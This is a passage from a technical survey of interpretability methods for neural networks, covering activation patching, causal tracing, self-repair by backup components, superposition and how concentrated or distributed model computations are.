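where a is the component's activation, m is the logit difference, and the gradient ∂m/∂a comes from the corrupted run. This is the first term of a Taylor expansion. It is exact if m is a linear function of a between the two values, and can be badly wrong if m curves.

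For example, suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the weight on the first is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If s is 10 in the run that receives the patch and −10 in the other run, patching s reduces w from almost 1 to almost 0. But the estimated change is only −0.0009, because the curve is nearly flat at s = 10, with a slope of about 0.000045. Where the curve is steep, the estimate can be too large. If s is 0 in the receiving run and −10 in the other, the slope is 0.25 and the estimated change is −2.5, although w can fall by at most 0.5.

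Estimates can also be correct for single components but wrong when added together. The OR network computes A + B − AB. In the clean run both components are 1, so the gradient for each is 0, and noising either one alone changes nothing. The two estimates sum to 0, but noising both components reduces the output from 1 to 0.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using such approximations to speed up the search in large models. Exact patching of the top-ranked components can then reveal overestimates, but it will miss components that the estimate wrongly ranked low.

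### Causal tracing of facts

Activation patching became widely known through causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study how GPT models recall facts. They took a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the subject by adding random noise to its token vectors. They then restored clean activations and measured how far the probability of "Paris" recovered. Restoring MLP outputs had the largest effect in early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject, so they proposed that these MLP blocks retrieve the fact.

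Zhang and Nanda tested how much this location depends on the method. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and corrupted prompts either with random noise or by swapping the subject for another, such as the Colosseum. They then restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time at the last subject token. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 with random noise, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped subjects. Across different numbers of restored blocks, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

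Swapping tokens produced a sharper peak than noise on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J. Noise can also put a network into states it never encountered in training, and Zhang and Nanda found signs of this on the Mary and John task. On clean prompts, the three name movers, the copying heads Wang and colleagues identified, gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. When the second "John" became "Mary", the same pattern appeared with the names' roles exchanged. With noise instead of the swap, the heads divided their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other.

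Another group of heads largely determines where the name movers attend. Restoring this group's clean values gave a recovery of 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise, probably because the name movers were also receiving corrupted information from elsewhere. Noise also made one early head appear harmful, although other evidence shows that this head helps by marking that a name has occurred twice.

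The amount of noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than in the original experiments, a model can still complete the fact correctly. Patching then has little lost performance to restore.

Swapping tokens avoids these abnormal states, but the result still depends on which tokens are swapped. After corrupting the second "John", Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With either probability or logit difference as the metric, they detected at most one of the three name movers. When they instead corrupted the two names in the opening clause, they found all three with almost every version of the method. They suggest that the second comparison traces the identity of the names, which the name movers copy.

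Restoring several layers together also made the location look sharper. In the original setting, which corrupted inputs with noise and measured probability, restoring single MLP blocks produced only a weak peak around layer 15. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 blocks, restoring the blocks together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as summing their separate effects did. Several blocks may do together what none can do alone, as in the AND network, or restoring them all may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, the peak measures the effect of restoring the whole window, not just the layer at its centre.

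### Probability or logit difference

The choice of score shifted the location as well. For the factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLP blocks at the last subject token and divided them by the effects at the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

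Both rows give the last token less importance under logit difference. With random noise, the choice of score even reverses which tokens matter more.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the rest of the network has contributed. A component that adds the same amount to the logit in every run can therefore seem unimportant in one run and decisive in another when judged by probability.

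Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the Mary and John experiment with swapped tokens, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. A head needed an effect of about −0.027 to count as detected, and one head that Wang and colleagues had identified as harmful reached only −0.022. Logit difference has no such floor, and it detected the head.

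But a patch can improve the logit difference by breaking the model. In the earlier example, the wrong name's logit is 3.5 higher than the right name's in the corrupted run. A patch that damages the network enough to make the two logits equal would bring the difference to 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the two names' scores separately. A patch that restores the right answer should raise the right name's score, not just lower the wrong name's.

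### Detecting an injected concept

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used both directions of patching to study a language model's ability to report that someone has altered its activations. The experimenters added a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B. They asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought", and another language model judged the replies. When they added the vector at layer 37 of 62, Gemma reported a detection in 39.0% of trials across 500 concepts. It reported none in trials without an injection.

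For noising, the experimenters took runs with an injection and replaced the output of one later MLP block with its average output in runs without an injection. Replacing the layer-45 MLP's output had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. For denoising, they copied a component's output from a run with an injection into a run without one. This significantly raised the rate of reported detections only for the layer-45 MLP.

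The agreement between the two directions is good evidence that this block contributes to detection. About 62% of the original detection rate remained after noising layer 45, so the block is necessary for only part of the behaviour, although the paper describes MLP blocks at about this depth as necessary and sufficient. The block is also not sufficient on its own in the everyday sense, because its copied output already reflects how layers 38 to 44 processed the injected vector, just as the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example reflects the output of the head before it.

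No single attention head appeared to matter, although the evidence for this is less direct. The experimenters used gradients to select the 50 heads with the largest estimated influence on the choice between "Yes" and "No". They trained linear probes on the residual stream before and after each head added its output, to distinguish concepts the model usually detects from those it usually misses. On average, the heads changed the probes' accuracy by −0.1 ± 0.3 percentage points.

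This shows that the heads did not make the distinction easier to decode, but it does not show that the model would behave the same without them. Selecting heads by gradient could also have missed one with a saturated attention pattern. Stronger evidence comes from ablating a whole attention layer, which had little effect on detection. The paper leaves open whether attention contributes little or several layers can substitute for one another, as the components of the OR network can.

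The experimenters then used transcoders to look inside the MLP blocks. Transcoders are separately trained networks that approximate a block's computation as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. The experimenters selected the 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "No". Many of these were most active without an injection and became less active when the experimenters injected a concept strongly. On a sample of 100 concepts, resetting these features to the values they had without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their values from runs with an injection into runs without one raised reported detections to as much as 25.1%.

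The 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" had almost no effect in either direction. An injection therefore seems to work largely by suppressing a default "No". A search for features that favour "Yes" would have missed this mechanism.

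## Redundancy: components that take over when others are removed

If ablating a component has little effect, the component may be irrelevant, or other components may be able to replace it. In the OR network, removing A or B alone has no effect, but removing both changes the output from 1 to 0. Such a behaviour is overdetermined, meaning that several pathways are each sufficient for it.

### Interaction terms and Shapley values

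Let e(M) be the ablation effect of removing all the components in a set M at once. The interaction between A and B is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects leave out:

I(A, B) = e(A and B) − e(A) − e(B)

For the OR network this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For a set T of any size,

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) e(R)

where R runs over all subsets of T, including T itself, and |R| is the number of components in R. The joint effect e(M) is then the sum of I(T) over every non-empty subset T of M. If three components could each produce the output alone, removing any one or two of them would have no effect, and removing all three would have effect 1. The only interaction that isn't zero is the one among all three, so even a complete test of pairs would find nothing.

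Researchers usually patch components one at a time and use the resulting scores to choose a set. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that these scores may not predict the effect of changing the components together, because any pair or larger subset can interact. The paper demonstrates one such interaction in the Mary and John circuit.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the joint effect among the components. A component's Shapley value is the effect of removing it, averaged over all possible removal orders. In the OR network, removing A has an effect of 0 if A is removed first and 1 if B is already gone, so A's Shapley value is ½. B's is also ½, and the two add up to the joint effect of 1. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies the measure to a smooth version of this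 network, a + b − ab, and notes that computing an exact Shapley value generally takes 2^(k−1) tests for k pathways.

In the AND network, which needs both components, the Shapley values are also ½ each. But removing either component, or both, has effect 1, so the interaction is −1. Unlike the Shapley value, the sign of the interaction therefore distinguishes components that can replace each other from components that are both indispensable.

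The word "redundancy" is used both when removing components together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects and when it has a smaller one. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that, in a model trained on data from individual cells, removing two features together had on average 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each separately. For three features, the figure was 0.59. The paper calls this redundancy because the effects overlap, and concludes that nothing in the model requires several features at once. However, the AND network would show the same pattern, with a ratio of 0.5, even though it requires both of its components.

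Denoising either component of the OR network restores its output. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) similarly proves that when any number of components can each flip a decision alone, patching one of them is enough to flip it, even if ablating any single one doesn't change the decision.

### The discovery of self-repair

In GPT-2 small, three name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three, other late heads did more of the copying. They identified eight of these heads, which they called backup name movers. Researchers now use the term self-repair for any partial recovery of a behaviour after ablation that comes from changes in other components' contributions.

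In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair at the level of whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer, the effect of another attention layer grew. They also found MLP blocks that partly erase what earlier layers write. The result surprised them because nobody ablates a model in ordinary use, so the ability to withstand ablation seems to waste parameters. It also made it unclear whether to credit the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the components that compensate after its removal.

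Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined how individual neurons in an MLP block compensate for an ablated attention head. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the output of an attention head just before the last MLP block with that head's output on other text. For each of the 2% of tokens on which the block compensated most, they identified the neuron that contributed most to the compensation. This neuron typically had a negative direct effect in the intact run and a less negative one after the ablation, so some of the repair came from neurons subtracting less.

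Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to layer normalisation. This step divides the residual stream by its size, so if removing a head makes the stream smaller, whatever remains in it is scaled up.

### Ranking heads by how much their effect grows

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a method for finding backups. They began by measuring the interaction between the name movers and the eight known backups, setting heads to zero and recording how far the logit difference fell from its intact value of 2.57:

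| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint effect of all 11 heads is 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. Treating the name movers as one component and the backups as another gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, which is positive, as in the OR network. About half of the logit difference remains without these 11 heads, so other components must support the right answer too.

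Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. Suppose the output is

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 while the primary components are present and 0 after their removal, and b is the activation of a backup, which is 1. Another component also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is. Removing either component has no effect, and the gradient for each is 0, so the two have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect. Once q is 0, the output equals b. Removing the backup then takes the output from 1 to 0, while removing the irrelevant component still changes nothing. The formula can also be written as q + b − qb, which is the smooth OR network again.

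Their method therefore measures each head's effect twice:

score = size of the effect without the name movers − size of the effect with them

The size of an effect is the variance of the changes in all the logits, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores 0, while a backup should score above 0.

They ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and used AUC to measure how well the ranking separated the eight known backups from the rest. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest, so a random ranking would score 0.5.

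| Heads ranked by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect without the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect | 0.941 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name in the intact model | 0.96 |

The last two rankings need no ablation and still find the backups about as well as the growth score. They show that the backups can be identified from the intact GPT-2 small, at least by someone who already knows which heads are the name movers or what those heads attend to. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only scores based on a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect.

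A ranking can also have a high AUC and still produce many false positives when only 8 of 141 heads are backups. Four of the eight known backups were among the eight heads with the most growth, and six were among the top 20.

Gong and colleagues checked whether any damage of similar size would make the same heads more important. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the logit difference and overall change to the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, so the heads' increase in importance is specific to the loss of the name movers. Fixing the normalisation at its values from the intact model raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, which rules out rescaling as the cause.

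They also tested whether the backups' response contributes to the repair. They removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

The method's advantage is less clear in other models, where nobody has labelled the backups. In eight of these models, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, along with the ten other heads ranked highest by each method in turn. Averaged over model families, removing the heads chosen by growth did 6.70 times as much damage as removing random heads, compared with 6.86 times for heads chosen by a gradient-based score on the intact model. The method also requires the researcher to know the primary components in advance.

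### Compensation as released opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating components follow the same rule before and after an ablation. On their account, these components already oppose a signal in the intact model, and they oppose it less when it weakens. In the takeover account, by contrast, a backup starts to contribute, or contributes more, because another component has failed.

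Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they identified a core of one or two neurons that strongly affected the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement reduced the margin between the right and wrong verdicts by 52.7% to 56.6%, depending on the model.

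They conclude that the core carries more than half of the total effect, but its share is 26% to 28% when measured against a full reversal of the verdict. Replacing every activation with the partner's would cause that reversal, reducing the combined margin for both statements by 200%. The core's share is still large for one or two neurons.

The dose λ describes how much of its usual signal the core carries. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the partner statement, and m the midpoint between the two. Setting the neuron to a value v gives

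λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The dose is 1 in the intact model and −1 when the neuron takes its value from the partner. At the midpoint, the dose is 0 and the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is more than a full reversal, and +2 on the false statement, which is stronger than the normal signal. Zeroing a neuron therefore does not control the dose. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose reached 5.1 in magnitude when the two activations were close together.

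Ahmad and colleagues then examined 81 directions that could receive the core's signal, most of them single neurons. They held the core at several doses and, at each one, replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement. The resulting fall in the verdict margin is the direction's contribution, E. It is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. They fitted the line

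E = own + γλ

where own is the contribution at dose 0 and γ is the strength of the direction's coupling to the core.

For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B on true statements, own is −0.33 and γ is −0.73, so it contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 without the core's signal and 0.40 when the signal is reversed. Removing the signal raises the neuron's contribution by 0.73, so a researcher might call it a backup, even though its contribution is still negative.

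The coupling γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and positive for 16, which pass on the core's signal. These proportions do not describe the whole network, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variation at doses ½ and −½. A quadratic curve through the same three doses had about a sixth of the line's squared error, so the relationship is slightly curved. Beyond −1 the response levels off, so the line no longer fits. All four models performed the same task and gave the verdict in a single token, so the results may not extend to longer answers.

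Ahmad and colleagues also varied the dose of two name movers in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later-layer heads they tested followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of these were backup name movers. The steepest slope was −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next steepest, and it belonged to a head that McDougall and colleagues had already shown to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict.

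### Telling takeover from release

A negative slope fits both explanations. In the formula q + (1 − q)b, removing the backup lowers the output by 1 − q. As q falls gradually from 1 to 0, this contribution rises linearly, even though the backup never opposes anything. A completely dormant backup can therefore follow the dose law too.

The sign of a component's contribution in the intact model is more informative. For release, the component must lower the right answer's score before the ablation. For takeover, its contribution must start at zero or above and then grow. Gong and colleagues measured the direct contributions of three groups of heads to the logit difference:

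| Heads | Intact model | Without the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

As a group, the backup heads supported the right answer from the start, so reduced opposition to it cannot explain most of their gain. The other heads gained slightly more, and about two thirds of that gain, the rise from −0.77 to 0, could be reduced opposition. The totals do not show which of the 133 heads changed.

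Unlike a component that tracks the signal, one that switches on only after a failure should also contribute a constant amount until the signal falls below some threshold. When Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down to zero in four equal steps, the average effect of removing one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The effect starts above zero and grows almost linearly, so the backups are evidently partly active from the start and respond gradually, although averaging over heads and prompts could hide individual thresholds.

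Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some components might activate only under ablation. One candidate is head 6 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they zeroed all three name movers, but Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it when they changed two of them. The third name mover may have compensated first. Ahmad and colleagues also measured total effects rather than direct contributions.

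Both kinds of compensation can occur in the same run. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve the right name and defined repair as the direct contribution lost minus the actual fall in the logit difference. They split it into three parts:

repair = release + backup response + normalisation

Release is the change in the contribution of heads that suppress the predicted name. The backup response is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks, and normalisation is the effect of rescaling. Removing ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 was release and 0.51 was backup response. Some of the backup response may also be reduced suppression, from components not classified as suppressors.

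### Compensation and model size

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. For each model, they estimated the effect of removing retrieval heads that together directly contribute 0.5 logits. The smallest model recovered about 0.55 logits, so its logit difference ended slightly higher than before the removal. In the largest model, the logit difference fell by about 0.38.

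Much of this gap comes from release. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, the suppressing heads subtracted about 1.1 logits from the logit difference, compared with 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model, so the larger model had much less suppression to release.

In a second experiment, with about 0.8 logits of direct contribution removed, Gupta and colleagues held selected heads at their intact outputs to prevent them from responding. The table gives the resulting fall in the logit difference, where a negative value means that it rose:

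| Parameters | Contribution removed | All heads free to respond | Backups held | Backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

Large models still have useful backups. In the largest one, preventing the backups from responding caused a further loss of 0.30 logits, even though the net response of all its attention heads was only 0.07. Changes in other heads may partly cancel the backups' gains, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. The number of selected backups also rose, from one head in the 1-billion-parameter model to 34 in the largest.

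On this task, a small ablation effect is weaker evidence that a component is irrelevant in the smallest Pythia model than in the largest. The comparison includes only one trained model of each size. It also counts two suppressing heads in every model, although larger models may spread suppression over more heads. If some were missed, some of the repair due to release would be counted as backup response, but the total would not change.

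Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they reduced the precision of the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits instead of removing the heads. The share of the lost direct contribution that reached the output was 0.55 in the smallest model and 0.91 in the largest, with some variation in between. A compression method that seems harmless in a small model may therefore do more damage in a larger one.

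## Local and distributed codes

Removing a single component can have little effect because another component does the same job, or because the information lies in a pattern across many units, none of which holds it alone.

In a local code, one unit stands for one thing. In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. A sparse code lies in between, because each thing has a pattern of several units but only a small fraction of the units are active at any time, which is how Bricken (2025) describes sparsity in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*.

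Suppose a layer has 100 units, each either on or off. A local code can represent 100 things. A code that always switches on exactly five units has about 75 million patterns, and a code without restrictions has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The larger codes are worse at representing several things at once. A local code can show any combination of its 100 things by switching on several units, but in a dense code, two overlaid patterns may match the pattern for a third thing.

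### Origins in the study of the brain

A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that fires only when a person sees or thinks of their grandmother. Hu and colleagues recount that neuroscientists first proposed such highly selective cells, called gnostic cells, to explain how the brain represents objects. Later work turned to population codes, in which many cells carry the information jointly.

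Karl Lashley's lesion experiments, which spanned decades and which he reviewed in 1950, raised early doubts about strict localisation. He removed parts of the cortex from rats and tested them in mazes. The damage to their performance depended more on how much tissue he removed than on where he removed it, a pattern he called mass action. This pattern is consistent with a distributed code, but a simpler explanation is that rats can find their way by sight, smell or touch, and a larger lesion may disable more of these senses.

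In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described the advantages of distributed codes for artificial networks. These codes use units efficiently and represent similar things with similar patterns, so what a network learns about one thing carries over to others like it. Losing a few units makes many patterns slightly worse instead of deleting one thing completely, which researchers call graceful degradation.

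### What "distributed" can mean

Researchers call a capability distributed in several situations that need different experiments:

| Where the spread lies | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Over the units of one layer | Many units of a language model separate "the" from "dog", and removing one changes almost nothing | Remove the direction that the units share |
| Over layers and positions | A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination | Patch states and paths along the route |
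| Over duplicate pathways | Backup heads copy "Mary" after the name movers are gone | Remove several pathways together |

A computation can be spread out in one way but not in another. For example, it could use a single dedicated neuron in each of ten layers, making it local within each layer but spread across the depth of the network. Lashley's results are consistent with both a code spread over many cells and a set of duplicate pathways, since larger lesions would cause more damage in either case.

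### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and carries three features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Each feature, when present, adds its own vector to the layer's state:

French text = (1, 0)

dogs = (−½, 0.87)

money = (−½, −0.87)

The three vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's vector and replacing negative results with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The table gives the readings for French, dogs and money, in that order, when only one of them is present:

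| Feature present | Both neurons working | First neuron silenced | Second neuron silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dogs | 0, 1, 0 | 0, ¾, 0 | 0, ¼, ¼ |
| Money | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, ¾ | 0, ¼, ¼ |

Silencing the second neuron leaves the French feature intact but makes the dogs and money features indistinguishable. Silencing the first neuron removes the French feature, while the other two can still be read at three quarters of their original strength.

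Neither neuron is "the component" for any one feature, although the two lesions have clear and different effects. These effects look like a double dissociation, and a researcher might label the first neuron "French" because of them, but that neuron also supplies a quarter of the reading for dogs and a quarter for money. The second neuron is essential for telling dogs from money but is not specific to either.

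### Superposition

The two neurons hold three features in superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so at least two of the three feature vectors must overlap. Reading a feature that overlaps with others also picks up traces of them, which is called interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks learn such codes in training.

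In the example, ReLU removes all the interference when only one feature is present. If French text and dogs occur together, the state is (½, 0.87) and the readout for each is only ½. If all three features occur together, their vectors cancel and the state is (0, 0), the same as when none is present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no reader of any kind could tell these two cases apart.

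Superposition therefore pays when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. Shi and colleagues work this out for two features, f₁ and f₂, that share a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The network reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It makes a mistake only when both features are 1, because h is then 0 and so are both outputs. Its expected squared error is 2p². A network that stores f₁ perfectly and always reads f₂ as 0 has an expected squared error of p. Sharing h between the features therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below ½. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

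How well a feature can be recovered also depends on how it is read. The best linear reading accounts for 50% of each feature's variance however rare the features are, while the ReLU readings account for about 99% at p = 0.01. A linear probe could therefore give a mediocre result on a feature that the next layer recovers almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress 20 features of decreasing importance into five numbers and then reconstruct them. A network without ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, no matter how rarely features were present. A network with ReLU did the same when features were usually present. As features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

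They also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. If wᵢ is a feature's vector and ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, then

share of a dimension = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including feature i. In the three-feature example this is 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼), or ⅔. When the experimenters trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few fractions, among them ⅔ for triangles like this one and ½ for pairs of opposite vectors. They caution that such neat geometry may be peculiar to toy models.

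Larger spaces have far more room. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream typically have an overlap of about 0.036, where 1 means the same direction. If ten other features are present at strength 1, their combined interference on a given feature is typically about 0.11, which a small threshold can remove. With 1,000 others present, it would be about 1.1, more than the feature's own signal.

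### Neurons that respond to several things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition can produce such neurons, but they also occur without it. Suppose two neurons carry only two features, French = (0.71, 0.71) and dogs = (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons are polysemantic because each responds to both features. But the two vectors are at right angles, so the features do not interfere. Rotating the state by 45° would give each feature its own neuron without losing information.

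Asking whether a single entry of the residual stream is polysemantic hardly makes sense. An engineer could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights that read from and write to it. Apart from details such as normalisation, the model would then compute the same outputs from completely different entries. Elhage and colleagues call a basis "privileged" if the architecture makes its individual entries special. The neurons inside an MLP block form a privileged basis because the non-linear function acts on each one separately.

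Finding polysemantic neurons in a language model is therefore weak evidence of superposition. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and add that methods designed to recover superposed features can also return interpretable features where there is no superposition. A reader's comment on the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that a neuron that seems polysemantic may track one coherent concept that the researcher does not recognise. For example, someone who had never studied thermodynamics might not recognise a neuron that tracks entropy.

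### The argument against localisation

The argument that distributed codes defeat localisation has three premises:

1. Networks hold the information that a capability needs in distributed codes.
2. In a distributed code, each unit either matters little to the capability or matters to many others as well.
3. Localising a capability means finding units that matter to it and to little else.

If all three are true, nobody can localise a capability. Each of them holds in some cases, but none holds in general.

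Hu and colleagues cite a study of the prefrontal cortex by Rigotti and colleagues (2013), which supports the claim that codes are distributed because the details of the task could still be decoded without the individually selective neurons. To see how this can happen, suppose each of 100 neurons responds slightly more in one condition than in another, by 0.2 standard deviations, and their noise is independent. The condition can be identified from one neuron's response only 54% of the time, so a search for selective neurons may well reject all of them, even though it can be identified from their summed response 84% of the time.

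However, this result does not show that the animals' choices depended on the remaining neurons, or that the selective neurons were unimportant.

A pilot study in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 random neurons of a vision model with 100 random features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents a model's state using a few active features from a large set. An automated judge rated the features substantially more interpretable than the neurons. This suggests that neurons are often the wrong unit for describing what a network represents, but it does not show how many neurons a given behaviour needs.

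### How many neurons a behaviour needs

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B needs to make verbs agree with their subjects. They estimated each MLP neuron's influence from 300 pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", kept the most influential neurons, and fixed the others at their mean activations. On 40 new pairs, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's logit difference between the two verb forms. Fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of the difference.

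The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so this result is highly concentrated. The count slightly overstates the number of distinct neurons, because a neuron that matters at two token positions is counted twice. The comparison did not include the attention layers, which also contribute to agreement.

The result depends partly on the choice of unit. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many components when they used the individual values that each MLP block adds to the residual stream instead of the block's neurons. Each of those values is a weighted mixture of the neurons' activations, so the same computation can look concentrated in the neurons and distributed in the output. Circuits made of neurons were about as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features, but only with the better of two methods for estimating influence.

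All four sentence types in the experiment followed fixed templates, so the 200 neurons may not handle agreement in ordinary text. A behaviour can depend on few neurons for each kind of prompt but many overall. In Li and Subramani's addition task, for example, the important neurons mostly changed from one sum to the next.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) found a similar concentration in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Its units are channels, each applying one detector at every place in the image. For 50,000 images, they compared each channel's activation with its contribution, an estimate of how much the channel raises or lowers the score of the class the network chooses.

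At every depth examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were, and the contributions became more concentrated towards the output. Many channels in a layer can therefore be active when only a few affect a given decision. Recording activations alone would overstate how many channels that decision depends on.

They then grouped channels whose contributions tended to occur together. Removing the 2% of channels most involved in recognising black widow spiders greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. A network that kept only the leading channels for the class could recognise little else. The capability is therefore localised to a small set of units, which contradicts the premise that units in a distributed code cannot be specific. However, this case favours localisation, because each class has its own output unit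 and the nearby layers need to separate the classes.

### Single neurons with specific effects

Some individual units also have specific effects. Hu and colleagues cite Bau and colleagues (2020), who found units whose meaning was easy to interpret and changed the network's behaviour by manipulating them.

Arora and colleagues recently tested the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with a large estimated influence. They picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group,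 for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

One neuron in layer 23, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", had an especially clear role. Changing its activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of the 50 questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron seems to help turn a state's name into the name of its capital. It does not store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, since it has the same effect for other states. Arora and colleagues did not rule out other uses for the neuron. They also chose the 23 neurons by hand, which makes the six groups look tidier than the full set of 257.

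The neurons behind a model's true-or-false verdicts are another case in which one or two units have a large effect.

### Single neurons that everything depends on

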